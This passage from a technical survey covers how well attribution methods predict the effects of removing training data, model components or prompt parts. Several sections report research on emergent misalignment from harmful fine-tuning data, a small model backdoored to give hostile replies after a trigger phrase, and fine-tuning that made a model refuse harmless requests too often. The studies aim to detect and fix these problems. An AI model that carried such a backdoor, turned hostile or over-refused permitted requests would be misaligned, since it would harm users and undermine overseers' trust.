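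| Predictor B | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Predictor C | −2 | −1 | −3 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Predictor C has the lowest LDS but forecasts the output best by far. Predictor A is wrong by a factor of ten everywhere, which a user could fix by measuring a few ablations and rescaling. Rescaling would not fix predictor B, because it misses the one large fall.

Because LDS is a rank correlation and ignores size, it can compare the many methods whose scores have no fixed scale. It also doesn't matter whether the measured output is a probability or its logit, because both put the masks in the same order. LDS is enough to tell which of two deletions would do more harm, but not whether a deletion would push a classifier's margin below zero.

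LDS also tests only the sum of the scores, even when a method has a better predictor available. Heidari and colleagues give an example with two pairs of training groups, where the output is 1 if the training set includes at least one group from each pair. All four groups have a Shapley value of 1/4, so their sum predicts 1/2 for any two groups. Four of the six possible choices of two groups actually give 1, and the other two give 0. Rank correlation is undefined for a constant prediction, so LDS is undefined here even though the Shapley values are exactly right. In an experiment with eight groups, a kernel surrogate's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured outputs, while the Shapley values computed from the same surrogate had an LDS of 0.39.

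### Random masks and chosen removals

A predictor can do well on random masks and still fail on the removals that people care about. Suppose one sentence of a prompt adds 1 to the output, and five other sentences all state a second fact, which adds another 1 if at least one of them remains. For masks that keep each sentence with probability one half, the best additive predictor gives the first sentence a score of 1. Each of the five copies gets 1/16, because a copy matters only when the other four are missing. The Pearson correlation between predictions and outputs is 0.95. But if someone deletes all five copies from the full prompt, the predicted fall is 0.31 and the actual fall is 1. Only one random mask in 32 drops all five copies, so the test rarely includes this case.

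Scores fitted to random masks sometimes work for chosen removals too. Datamodels predicted the effects of removing chosen training images well, and Shah and colleagues had similar success with components. They used their scores to find filters that mattered for pictures of chain-link fences but not for other pictures. Zeroing eight of the network's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy about the same. This removal was very different from the masks used to fit the scores, which zeroed over 1,100 filters at a time. The result confirms the direction of the predicted effects but doesn't test their size.

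The top-$k$ drop tests only one chosen removal, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues report it alongside LDS, which covers arbitrary sets. The drop also has no known maximum, because finding the best set of five sentences would require trying every such set. A related measure, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* calls the brittleness test, counts how many top-ranked training examples must be removed before the model changes its answer. That number is easy to interpret, but it depends on how confident the model was initially.

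### Tests that moved between kinds

Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted LDS from training data to prompts with almost no change to the formula. They removed parts of the prompt instead of training examples, and ran one forward pass instead of retraining the model. Kang and colleagues later used LDS for regions of an image. Shah and colleagues ran much the same test on components but reported the Pearson correlation.

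In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied LDS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from data that its own actions produce. Removing one record changes the model and therefore the data it collects afterwards, so each retraining has to collect new data. Their method got an LDS of 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, while random attribution scores got an LDS slightly below zero.

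Removing the top-ranked units is also a common test for all three kinds. Park and colleagues tested TRAK this way on a model that matches pictures with captions. For each picture and caption they tested, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, and retrained. On average, this lowered the model's similarity score for the pair by 0.36. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair lowered it by only 0.11.

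When LDS is applied to another kind of attribution, the random subsets may no longer all have the same size. They do in Park and colleagues' test, so adding 1 to every score raises all the predictions equally and doesn't change their order. If the masks vary in size, a method can get some correlation just by counting units. This is probably how random scores reached 0.31 in Kang and colleagues' test on images. An LDS of 0.3 could therefore be a good result for training data but no better than random scores for image regions.

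### Training noise sets a ceiling

Training noise is a bigger obstacle to comparison. Park and colleagues point out that attribution to training data can't explain differences between seeds. Averaging five models per subset reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculate how much the remaining noise lowers the correlation. Let $F(S)$ be the average output, over all possible seeds, of models trained on subset $S$. It varies between subsets with variance $\sigma_F^2$, which is the signal. The output of one trained model varies around $F(S)$ with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which is the noise. If the predictions have a Pearson correlation of $\rho$ with $F$, then averaging $R$ models per subset gives

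$\rho_R = \dfrac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}, \qquad \lambda = \dfrac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_F^2}$

The noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it doesn't change their covariance with the outputs. But it adds $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ to the variance of the outputs. Calculating a correlation involves dividing by the square root of that variance, so the noise moves the correlation toward zero. Charles Spearman described this effect in 1904.

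The median noise-to-signal ratio $\lambda$ was 3.43 for a small image network trained on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. On CIFAR-10, changing the seed adds more than three times as much variance to the output as changing which half of the images the network trains on. The ratios for the language models are probably lower partly because both start from fixed pretrained weights, which removes one source of randomness.

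A perfect predictor has $\rho = 1$, so the formula gives the highest correlation that any method can expect to reach.

| What the researcher measures | $\lambda$ | One run per mask | Five runs | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, retrained | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT on questions, retrained | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | Over 0.99 |
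| Fixed model, one forward pass | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling on $R^2$ is the square of the Pearson ceiling, so for CIFAR-10 it is 0.23 with one run per subset and 0.59 with five. The ceiling on LDS is about 0.46 with one run and 0.75 with five, if predictions and outputs roughly follow a joint normal distribution. Raising the Pearson ceiling for CIFAR-10 to 0.95 would take 32 runs per subset. These figures use the median ratio, and the ceiling is higher for pictures whose margins depend more strongly on the training data.

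Tests that zero filters or delete sentences have no such ceiling, because repeating the forward pass gives the same result. The noise can return if the researcher draws replacement activations at random, or measures freshly sampled answers instead of the probability of a fixed response. Some measurements on training data also have no ceiling. MAGIC's counterfactuals repeat one fixed training run, so they contain no seed noise, and a high score on them isn't comparable with a score measured over new seeds.

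The same score can therefore leave very different amounts of room for improvement. COAR had an average correlation of 0.74 with the measured outputs of a fixed CIFAR-10 network, which leaves about 45% of the variance in a typical picture's margin for the predictor to explain. A data attribution method with a correlation of 0.74 over five retrainings would be at 96% of the highest correlation it could reach.

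Noise doesn't fully explain every low score, though. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, TRAK had an LDS of 0.355 on CIFAR-10 with five runs per subset. Correcting for a ratio of 3.43 would raise that to about 0.46, still far from 1.

### Correcting the scores

Vary and colleagues remove the effect of the noise by estimating its size. With at least two runs per subset, they can estimate $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from how much runs on the same subset disagree. They then subtract $\sigma_\varepsilon^2/R$ from the variance of the averaged outputs to estimate the signal variance, and use that estimate in the correlation in place of the noisy variance.

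Researchers can therefore use their compute to train on more subsets. For a fixed number of training runs, averaging more seeds per subset reduces the noise but leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. According to Vary and colleagues' error bounds, halving the error takes about eight times as many runs with plain averaging, even with the best split between seeds and subsets, and four times as many with the correction. On CIFAR-10, the correction with two runs per subset removed much of the bias that remained after averaging 20 runs. Two runs per subset were also enough to reproduce the usual five-run score, including its bias, which some researchers may want for comparison with older results. This took two to five times fewer retrainings in total.

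A second bias comes from using too few subsets. With $m$ subsets, the expected value of the measured rank correlation is

$\rho_s + \dfrac{3(\tau - \rho_s)}{m+1}$

where $\rho_s$ is the true rank correlation and $\tau$ is Kendall's τ, which is usually closer to zero. If $\rho_s$ is 0.46 and $\tau$ is 0.32, five subsets understate the correlation by 0.07 on average, and 100 subsets by 0.004. Averaging over thousands of test pictures doesn't help, because the error tends to go the same way for all of them. After Vary and colleagues corrected for it, 32 subsets gave as accurate an LDS for TRAK on CIFAR-10 as 96 did without the correction. This bias has nothing to do with training, so it also affects an LDS measured on a handful of prompt ablations. With prompts, though, it is easy to run more.

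Attribution scores are also noisy, because many methods compute them from one trained model that could have turned out differently. This noise lowers the correlation in the same way, and averaging scores over several models reduces the noise. Vary and colleagues could usually predict the benefit of a large ensemble from two members. Their forecasts were within 0.008 of the measured LDS, although the noisiest version of TRAK needed five members on CIFAR-10. They also published the outputs of all their retrained models, including 12,000 for CIFAR-10, so other researchers can test new methods on the same tasks without retraining anything.

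### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Even with these corrections, raw scores aren't comparable across the three kinds. A correlation also depends on how much the output varies between masks, and researchers choose separately for each kind what share of units to remove. Dropping half of the training images has no natural equivalent for filters. Changing the share removed can change the result a lot, as the earlier example of two redundant sentences showed.

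A fair comparison would use the same network design, dataset, images and output function for all three kinds. All the predictors would have the same form, such as a sum of scores. The researcher would set the share of units removed for each kind so that the true output varied by about the same amount, and within each kind every mask would remove the same number of units. The results for training data would need correcting for noise. Reporting the typical error in units of the margin would also help, because a correlation does not measure the size of the error.

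The comparison also needs a reference for how well any sum of scores could predict. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as an "oracle" for LDS, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a regression on enough ablations of a prompt in similar terms. Comparing a method with such a regression would separate the method's own errors from those caused by interactions that no sum can capture. The removal rules would still differ, so counterfactuals with equal test scores would be equally predictable but not necessarily equivalent.

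### When retraining is too costly

Testing data attribution usually takes hundreds of retrainings. *Bergson* (2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, retrained GPT-2 400 times to test four methods on 50 texts. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, consider this infeasible for larger language models and instead test attribution scores on three practical tasks: choosing training data that improves a model, finding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, and finding the examples that taught a model a particular fact. No method was best at all three.

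A method's success at choosing training data is weak evidence that its counterfactual predictions are accurate. When Jiao and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model further on randomly chosen text, it averaged 49.83% on seven benchmarks. Selecting text by directly measuring how one training step on it changed the loss on a reference dataset raised the average to 50.36%. Selecting it with a classifier that rates how educational a text is, without using the model, raised the average to 50.63%. Rerunning a method with another seed changed the average by no more than 0.1 points. Selection by measured effects may have done worse because the reference dataset differed from the benchmarks. Still, a method that predicted those effects perfectly would have scored below the classifier, which doesn't predict effects.

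Fact-finding tests have a different weakness, because their labels mark the examples that state a fact, which may not be the ones the model learned it from. Park and colleagues showed this with an older benchmark. BM25, a search method based on shared words, scored 0.77 out of 1 for ranking the labelled passages highly, and TRAK scored 0.42. They then retrained the model without the passages each method picked. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 34% without TRAK's picks, but by only 10% without BM25's and 12% without the labelled passages. They suggest that the model may combine other facts or learn from sentence patterns. For example, a passage saying that people from Bulgaria are Bulgarian could help it work out the word for people from Korea.

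Jiao and colleagues made word matching less useful by planting false facts in some of the training examples, for instance by replacing Microsoft with Google. Each method had to find the examples behind the model's false answers. To check the methods' rankings, they removed each method's ten top-ranked examples for each replaced name, retrained the model and counted how often it still gave the false answer.

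On this task, the substitute and the check mostly ranked the methods similarly. Calculated from the published figures, the rank correlation between the share of planted examples in a method's top 50 and the effect of removing its picks is 0.72 for seven methods on Pythia-1B, 0.58 for the same seven on Llama-3.2-1B, and 1 for five methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Even when the rankings match perfectly, methods with similar shares can differ greatly in the effect of removal. On Llama-3.1-8B, a method that compares gradients and one that compares the model's internal representations both found about 63% of the planted examples. After removal and retraining, the model still gave the false answer 1% of the time for the gradient method and 20% for the representation method.

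On the safety task, the two tests disagreed more. With Llama-3.1-8B and one set of unsafe examples, the method that compares representations ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.98, while LESS, a gradient method, reached 0.77. Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained. The share of fully unsafe answers rose from 60% to 74% with the first method and fell to 55% with LESS. The rise is hard to attribute to the removal, since nearly all of the first method's 30 examples were unsafe. Training noise is a plausible explanation, because the averages cover five rounds of answers but not repeated training runs. A removal-and-retraining check therefore needs several seeds as much as LDS does.

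For fine-tuning on this scale, LDS itself may be practical. With 32 subsets and two runs each, it would take 64 training runs. Jiao and colleagues report that fine-tuning for the safety task on one graphics processor takes about 4 hours for a billion-parameter model and 24 hours for an 8-billion-parameter one, so the test would take about 256 processor-hours for the smaller model and 1,536 for the larger. The 32-subset figure comes from CIFAR-10, with 2,000 test pictures and outputs averaged over 40 seeds. A test on fewer examples with more noise would probably need more subsets.

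## Which training examples formed a given internal component?

The output functions so far have measured a model's answer, but they can also measure something inside the model. For example, $f(v)$ could be how strongly one attention head copies repeated text, with training examples still as the units. This is the simplest way to join data attribution and component attribution, because only the output function changes.

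Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, tried an early version on image classifiers. To find out which training images taught a network to represent snakes, they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from one layer's activations whether a picture shows a snake. They then used TRAK to score training images by their effect on the probe's predictions. When they removed the 10,000 top-ranked images, roughly 8% of the training set, and retrained the network, new probes detected snakes as accurately as before. They conclude that many images contribute a little to the concept and no small group is essential. However, they trained the new probes on the same snake pictures, so the result shows that the layer could still separate snakes from other pictures, but not that it did so in the same way.

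### Mechanistic Data Attribution step by step

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) chose a component whose job is well understood in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*: the induction head, which continues repeated text. If a document has mentioned "Marta Lindqvist" and "Marta" appears again, an induction head makes "Lindqvist" more likely as the next word. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define these heads by two properties, which they test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises that token's raw score (copying). An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which gives each position information about the token before it.

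The method has four steps:

1. Locate the component. Chen and colleagues track each head's prefix-matching score, the average attention it pays to the correct earlier token, and find the period of training when the score climbs from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. In Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, they analysed steps 1,000 to 1,999, which used 1,024,000 training samples.
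2. Choose a probe function, a number that measures how well the component does its job. For an induction head, it is the amount that the head's output directly adds to the raw scores of the tokens that copying would predict, measured on repeated random sequences.
3. Estimate how each training sample affects the probe function through the component's own parameters.
4. Rank the samples by their estimated effects.

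Step 3 uses the influence function derived earlier, without the factor $1/n$ and with the probe function as the output:

$I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^{\top}\, \hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}$

Here $z$ is a training sample, $L(z)$ is the model's loss on it, and $\theta_{\text{sub}}$ is the component's parameters. The gradient on the right is the direction in which those parameters would move to strengthen the head. The gradient on the left, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes them. $\hat H$ is the EK-FAC estimate of the curvature for those parameters alone. A positive score means that giving the sample more weight should strengthen the head.

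Suppose the head has only two parameters, $\hat H$ is the identity matrix, and the probe's gradient is (2, 1). A sample with a loss gradient of (−1, 0) then scores 2. A sample with a loss gradient of (0.5, −1) scores 0, because it moves the parameters in a direction that leaves the probe function unchanged.

An induction head has four parameter matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Chen and colleagues compute one score for the query and key matrices together and one each for the value and output matrices, then add the three scores. For previous-token heads, they use only the query and key matrices, and the probe function is the head's attention to the preceding token.

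Restricting the calculation to one head saves compute but leaves out a sample's indirect effects through the rest of the model, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a sample that improves the previous-token head can help the induction head to form, but the formula doesn't count this because it holds the rest of the model fixed. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, whereas here the head is still changing fast. The ranking therefore needs to be tested by retraining.

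### What happened when the top samples were deleted or repeated

Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, using the original seed and data order. In one test, they blocked the gradients of the top-ranked samples, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of 0 in one fixed run. In another, they inserted extra copies of the samples at a chosen step. For the 14M model, they used 100,000 samples, just under 10% of those they had scored. They describe 10% as the maximum throughout, although the copies inserted for the 160M model came to about 12%.

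Deleting the top samples delayed or weakened the heads in all four models, while deleting the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Adding extra copies of the top samples made the heads form sooner than random insertions did. The results were similar for previous-token heads.

The top samples contain a lot of repetition. Many come from LaTeX, the markup language for scientific documents, or from XML files, including one that lists screen colours as long, nearly identical strings of encoded data. Others are database rows, program code or meaningless text such as "Aczg" over and over. To test whether a simple search for repeated phrases would work as well, Chen and colleagues compared the top samples with others matched for repeated two- and three-token sequences, subject area and entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The top samples had a larger effect. The ranking worked less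 well when the probe function measured only where the head attended and not what it copied.

Chen and colleagues also checked the result with component attribution. They zeroed the head in the 14M model at different points in training and measured how far the correct token's raw score fell on a copying task. The deletion, duplication and control runs ranked in the same order by this leave-one-out effect as by their prefix-matching scores, so the data had changed the head's contribution to the output as well as its pattern of attention.

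These tests cover only the top of the ranking and don't show whether the predicted changes are the right size. A more demanding test would be to delete random subsets of the training data, retrain, and compare the predicted head scores with the measured ones, as the linear datamodeling score does for outputs. The retraining should be feasible for a 14-million-parameter model.

The findings also suggest that researchers can use a small model in place of a larger one to find the training examples that form a component. Chen and colleagues had another language model extract about 900 patterns from the 14M model's top 2,000 samples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction score at the end of the test period by 10% to 16% in all four models. The 160M model's score rose from 0.508 to 0.558 with these patterns, but only to 0.521 with patterns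 from its own top samples. Induction heads suit this approach better than most heads because researchers can identify them in any model by what they do.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The top samples for these models had more abstract repetition, such as tables of monthly figures and lists of similar search phrases. Retraining would have taken too much compute, so nobody has tested whether these samples affect the heads.

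### The samples changed the speed more than the outcome

The runs with deleted samples and those with extra copies eventually reached similar head scores, so the top samples affected how fast the heads formed much more than whether they formed. Other results from the 14M model support this. High-scoring samples occurred evenly throughout the period, with no cluster just before the sudden rise. Samples from steps 1,000 to 1,100 also worked as replacements for those from steps 1,400 to 1,500. The head even continued to develop when Chen and colleagues blocked the gradients of a random 95% of samples.

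This looks like the redundancy that causes problems for additive scores. The model can learn copying from many samples, so others can make up for the loss of a few. Chen and colleagues estimate that the top 10% of samples account for at most half of the total influence, and much of the training signal for copying remained after the deletions.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, removed far more of that signal. They trained a billion-parameter model, leaving out the loss on any token it could predict by copying the continuation of an earlier matching pair of tokens. This excluded 31.7% of tokens throughout training. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. Excluding the same number of random tokens barely affected copying in the first 5,000 steps. So the outcome depends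 on the data, but more on a pattern throughout the training set than on any tenth of the samples. Şahin and colleagues also cite Wang and Murfet (2026), who used measures called susceptibilities to choose token weights that could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a very small model.

### Did the heads cause in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions using earlier parts of the text. They measured this ability by subtracting the loss on the 50th token from the loss on the 500th. In small models with only attention layers, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had only correlational evidence, such as induction heads and in-context learning appearing at the same point in training.

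Chen and colleagues used a similar score, replacing the loss on the 50th token with the average loss over the first 50. Deleting the top samples weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and adding copies of them strengthened both. They describe this as direct causal evidence for the hypothesis, while allowing that other factors could be involved. The experiment is good evidence that the data affected both, but it doesn't show that the heads were responsible for the change in in-context learning, because repetitive samples could also improve it through other parts of the model.

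The score is also a problem because text repeats itself, so copying alone can improve predictions late in a document. Şahin and colleagues instead tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives worked examples and the model has to solve a new problem. They chose 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China.

| | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens excluded |
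|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix-matching score above 80% at any point | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Average accuracy when no example had the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model with weaker induction heads did about as well overall, and better when the examples never included the correct answer. The ordinary model's sudden improvement on the score based on token losses disappeared once Şahin and colleagues left out tokens that copying could predict. Some copying survived in the model with weaker heads, so they can't rule out a smaller role for induction heads. But Chen and colleagues' result mainly supports a link between induction heads and copying, and is little evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

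### From a head to a concept

Someone who wants to know why a model has become malicious may not know which head to examine. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use a direction in the activations of one layer instead. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$ and $v$ is a direction associated with a trait such as "evil", the output function is

$f_v(x) = v \cdot a(x)$

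They put this into an influence function that covers the model's attention layers, not just one head. Ordinary influence functions explain the loss on a particular response, and often pick out training examples that share its wording. For a response about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the top examples from ordinary influence functions involved legal terms and tax relief. When the target was the "evil" direction, the top examples involved crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

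Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mistaken arithmetic. Such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The team removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples, retrained the model and had another language model rate its answers. With Qwen2.5-7B and the "evil" trait, Concept Influence controlled the ratings best on all four datasets. For sycophancy, a simpler method did better on two of the datasets. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the full dataset.

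The simpler methods skip most of the calculation. The simplest, vector filtering, measures how strongly a training example activates the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, which also needs a curvature estimate beforehand. Kowal and colleagues derive these methods as approximations to Concept Influence by replacing large matrices with the identity matrix, which isn't guaranteed to be accurate. Vector filtering sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, where the examples don't look evil.

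Vector filtering did best on a real collection of conversations, a small share of which were toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all of them raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% that vector filtering ranked safest gave the same score, with a rating of 0.8. This result is useful for choosing data, but vector filtering doesn't estimate what training on an example would do. The tests also rated the model's answers instead of measuring $f_v$ after retraining, so they provide only indirect evidence about the counterfactual that Concept Influence estimates.

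Targeting an internal component can also help when nobody has an example of the bad behaviour. In a small test, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter model to give hostile responses after a trigger phrase. They compared internal features across models and datasets with and without the hidden behaviour, and selected the features that had emerged with it. Attribution to these features ranked the responsible training examples highly, with an average precision of about 0.95. This search can be done without knowing the trigger, as long as the data containing it is available.

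### Attribution to a fitted rule

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, extend the idea to behaviour that depends on many features. They study how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses harmful requests. Using 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, they fit a weighted sum to the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't":

$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$

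Each row of $X$ holds the feature activations for one prompt, and $Y$ holds the log-probabilities. The paper calls the weights $W$ the model's symbolic policy, and $\lambda$ limits their size. The method then takes one training step on a single example, measures how the activations and log-probabilities change, and uses these changes to calculate how much each weight in $W$ shifts. The result separates a change in how the model represents a request from a change in how readily it refuses.

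One training example taught the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog. As intended, it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes. It also strengthened the link between refusal and a feature that responds to questions about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link between refusal and a feature about copyright permission. A single influence score for refusal would have hidden these side effects.

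The weighted sum looks like the additive predictors in earlier sections, but Habibi and colleagues fit it to natural differences between prompts, not to ablations. Its weights therefore don't predict what would happen if someone disabled a feature. In most of their fits, the largest positive weight belongs to a feature that is less active when the model refuses. The sum also describes the model only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it classified 69.6% of responses correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common response. A training example could therefore have a large effect on the sum without much affecting the model's decisions.

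To test the method, Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, then repeated the training without examples that seemed to affect the wrong features. They chose which examples to remove either by a numerical threshold or by having people review those the method had flagged. The table shows results on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Correct responses | Harmful requests refused | Refusals that were justified |
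|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 74% | 94.9% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% | 71.9% |
| Without examples removed by threshold | 80.0% | 96% | 72.7% |
| Without examples removed after review | 84.0% | 96% | 77.4% |

The gain of 4.5 percentage points from human review amounts to nine prompts and comes from one training run. The full dataset made the model refuse too often, so removing almost any set of refusal examples might have helped. Habibi and colleagues didn't compare their selection with random removals of the same size and composition, and they say such a comparison is necessary before crediting the method.

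### What a component target adds, and the errors it brings

Component attribution alone could establish that a particular head helps Pythia-14M copy, but not that lists of encoded screen colours help such a head form. If a model completes "Marta" with "Lindqvist", data attribution on that output produces scores that combine the effect of samples that taught the model to copy with the effect of samples that mention Marta Lindqvist. Chen and colleagues' probe function uses random tokens, so a sample can't score well just by containing the right name.

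The combined scores still have the influence function's weaknesses, including its poor handling of redundant examples. They also depend on the choice of component. In the 160M model, changing the data weakened some heads and strengthened others, and one head's induction score fell by 0.26. This resembles self-repair, and it means a single head's decline can overstate the decline in the model's ability to copy.

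Combining the two kinds of attribution also creates a problem that neither has alone. A picture's correct label stays the same across retrained networks, but the role of "head 3 in layer 3" may change. A network with different starting values could form its induction head elsewhere, and the score measured at the original location would then drop sharply even though the network copied just as well. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the original seed, so their results describe particular training runs. Konz and colleagues instead train a new probe for each network, which lets them average over seeds but may pick out a different direction each time. For induction heads, a researcher could measure the strongest induction head in each network, wherever it forms.

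## What could be learned by changing data, components and inputs together?

Suppose a language model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt, and three units may be responsible: a group of fine-tuning examples, an attention head and a phrase in the prompt. Let $d$ be 1 if the model trained on the group and 0 if it didn't, and define $c$ and $x$ in the same way for the head and the phrase. The output is the margin by which the model prefers the unsafe answer. Here are two formulas that the margin might follow:

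| Units kept | $d \cdot c \cdot x$ | $d + c + x - 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 0 | −1 |
| None | 0 | −2 |

Removing any one unit lowers the margin from 1 to 0 under both formulas, so separate data, component and input attributions would give the same leave-one-out scores for both, however accurately researchers measured them. Removing two units distinguishes the formulas, because the margin stays at 0 under the product and falls to −1 under the sum.

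The product describes a single route to the unsafe answer. The examples taught the head to respond to the phrase, so removing any one of the three stops the behaviour. Once the phrase is gone, someone trying to fix the model gains nothing more on this prompt by retraining without the examples. The sum describes three independent influences, so each further removal makes the unsafe answer less likely.

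A cross term measures how far one removal changes the effect of another. For the training group and the head, it is

$f(1,1,x) - f(0,1,x) - f(1,0,x) + f(0,0,x)$

With the phrase present, the cross term for the group and the head is 1 under the product and 0 under the sum. A nonzero value means that the head's effect depends on whether the model trained on the group. A nonzero cross term for the head and the phrase would show that the head's effect depends on the phrase, and one for the group and the phrase would show that training on the group changed how the model responds to the phrase. Under the product, deleting the phrase lowers the cross term for the group and the head from 1 to 0. This change is the three-way term, and it is evidence that all three units belong to the same route. As with interactions between units of the same kind, the size of these terms depends on the scale of the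 output function.

### Methods that join two of the three

No published study fits one predictor to ablations of data, components and inputs together. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers increasingly study a model's internals for clues about where a behaviour came from, then check those clues with data attribution. Chen and colleagues linked training samples to induction heads. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) links training data to inputs by showing which pixels of a test image are relevant to each influential training image.

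*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du et al., 2025) divides an output among training examples, parameters and training steps. Suppose one step raises a parameter by 0.10, of which example A contributes 0.06 and example B 0.04, and the output rises by 5 for each unit of that parameter. A then gets a credit of 0.3 and B a credit of 0.2. The credits for every step and parameter, plus separate ones for weight decay (a rule that shrinks the parameters slightly at each step), add up exactly to the change in the output since training began. In tests on three small networks, the sum reproduced all of their classification decisions.

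The credits describe one training run, so they don't directly predict a run without example A, in which every later step would also change. Eichin and colleagues did test the parameter scores by pruning a small image network. The network stayed about as accurate as one pruned with an established method that retrains after each round of pruning. They point out that their method gives no scores for parts of the input.

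### Measuring how a component responds to data

The research programme in *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring cross terms between data and components. It adapts the physics concept of magnetic susceptibility, which is how strongly a material's magnetisation responds to a small external field. For a neural network, a small shift in the training data replaces the field, and a measure of one component replaces the magnetisation.

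The shift mixes a little of another kind of text, such as legal opinions, into the training distribution:

$q_h = (1-h)\,q + h\,q'$

Here $q$ is the ordinary data, $q'$ is the added text and $h$ is its share. To measure a component $C$, Baker and colleagues keep the other parameters at their trained values and move only those of $C$. The measure $\phi_C(w)$ is the resulting rise in loss on the ordinary data. They average it over many parameter settings $w$ near the trained ones, giving more weight to settings with a low loss. The average is high if small changes to the component do a lot of damage. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as $h$ increases from 0:

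$\chi = \dfrac{1}{n\beta}\,\dfrac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\ \Delta L\big]$

$\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on the added text minus the loss on the ordinary data, and $n\beta$ sets how strongly the average favours settings with a low loss.

The equation is useful because estimating the covariance doesn't require training on the shifted data. Shifting the data multiplies the weight of each setting by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, so settings that suit the new text gain relative weight. Suppose two settings are equally likely, one with $\phi_C = 1$ and $\Delta L = 0$, the other with $\phi_C = 3$ and $\Delta L = 2$. The average of $\phi_C$ is 2 and the covariance is 1, so the susceptibility is −1. If $n\beta h$ is 0.1, the formula predicts that the average will fall by 0.1, to 1.9. Reweighting the two settings exactly also gives 1.90.

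Real networks have too many settings to list, so Baker and colleagues sample them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an algorithm that takes gradient steps with random noise added. The researchers also add a pull back towards the trained weights. Each component needs a separate set of samples. Covering all 384 attention heads of one saved model cost about \$2,000 at 410 million parameters and \$5,000 at 1.4 billion.

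A susceptibility resembles the cross term for a training group and a head, but the data mixture shifts slightly instead of losing the group, and the head's weights move a little instead of going to zero. For individual tokens, Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between susceptibilities and the change in loss after ablating a head. They take this to mean that susceptibilities contain new information. That may be right, but the low correlation also means that susceptibilities can't simply replace ablations in predicting the effects of removals.

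### What the matrix revealed in a small model

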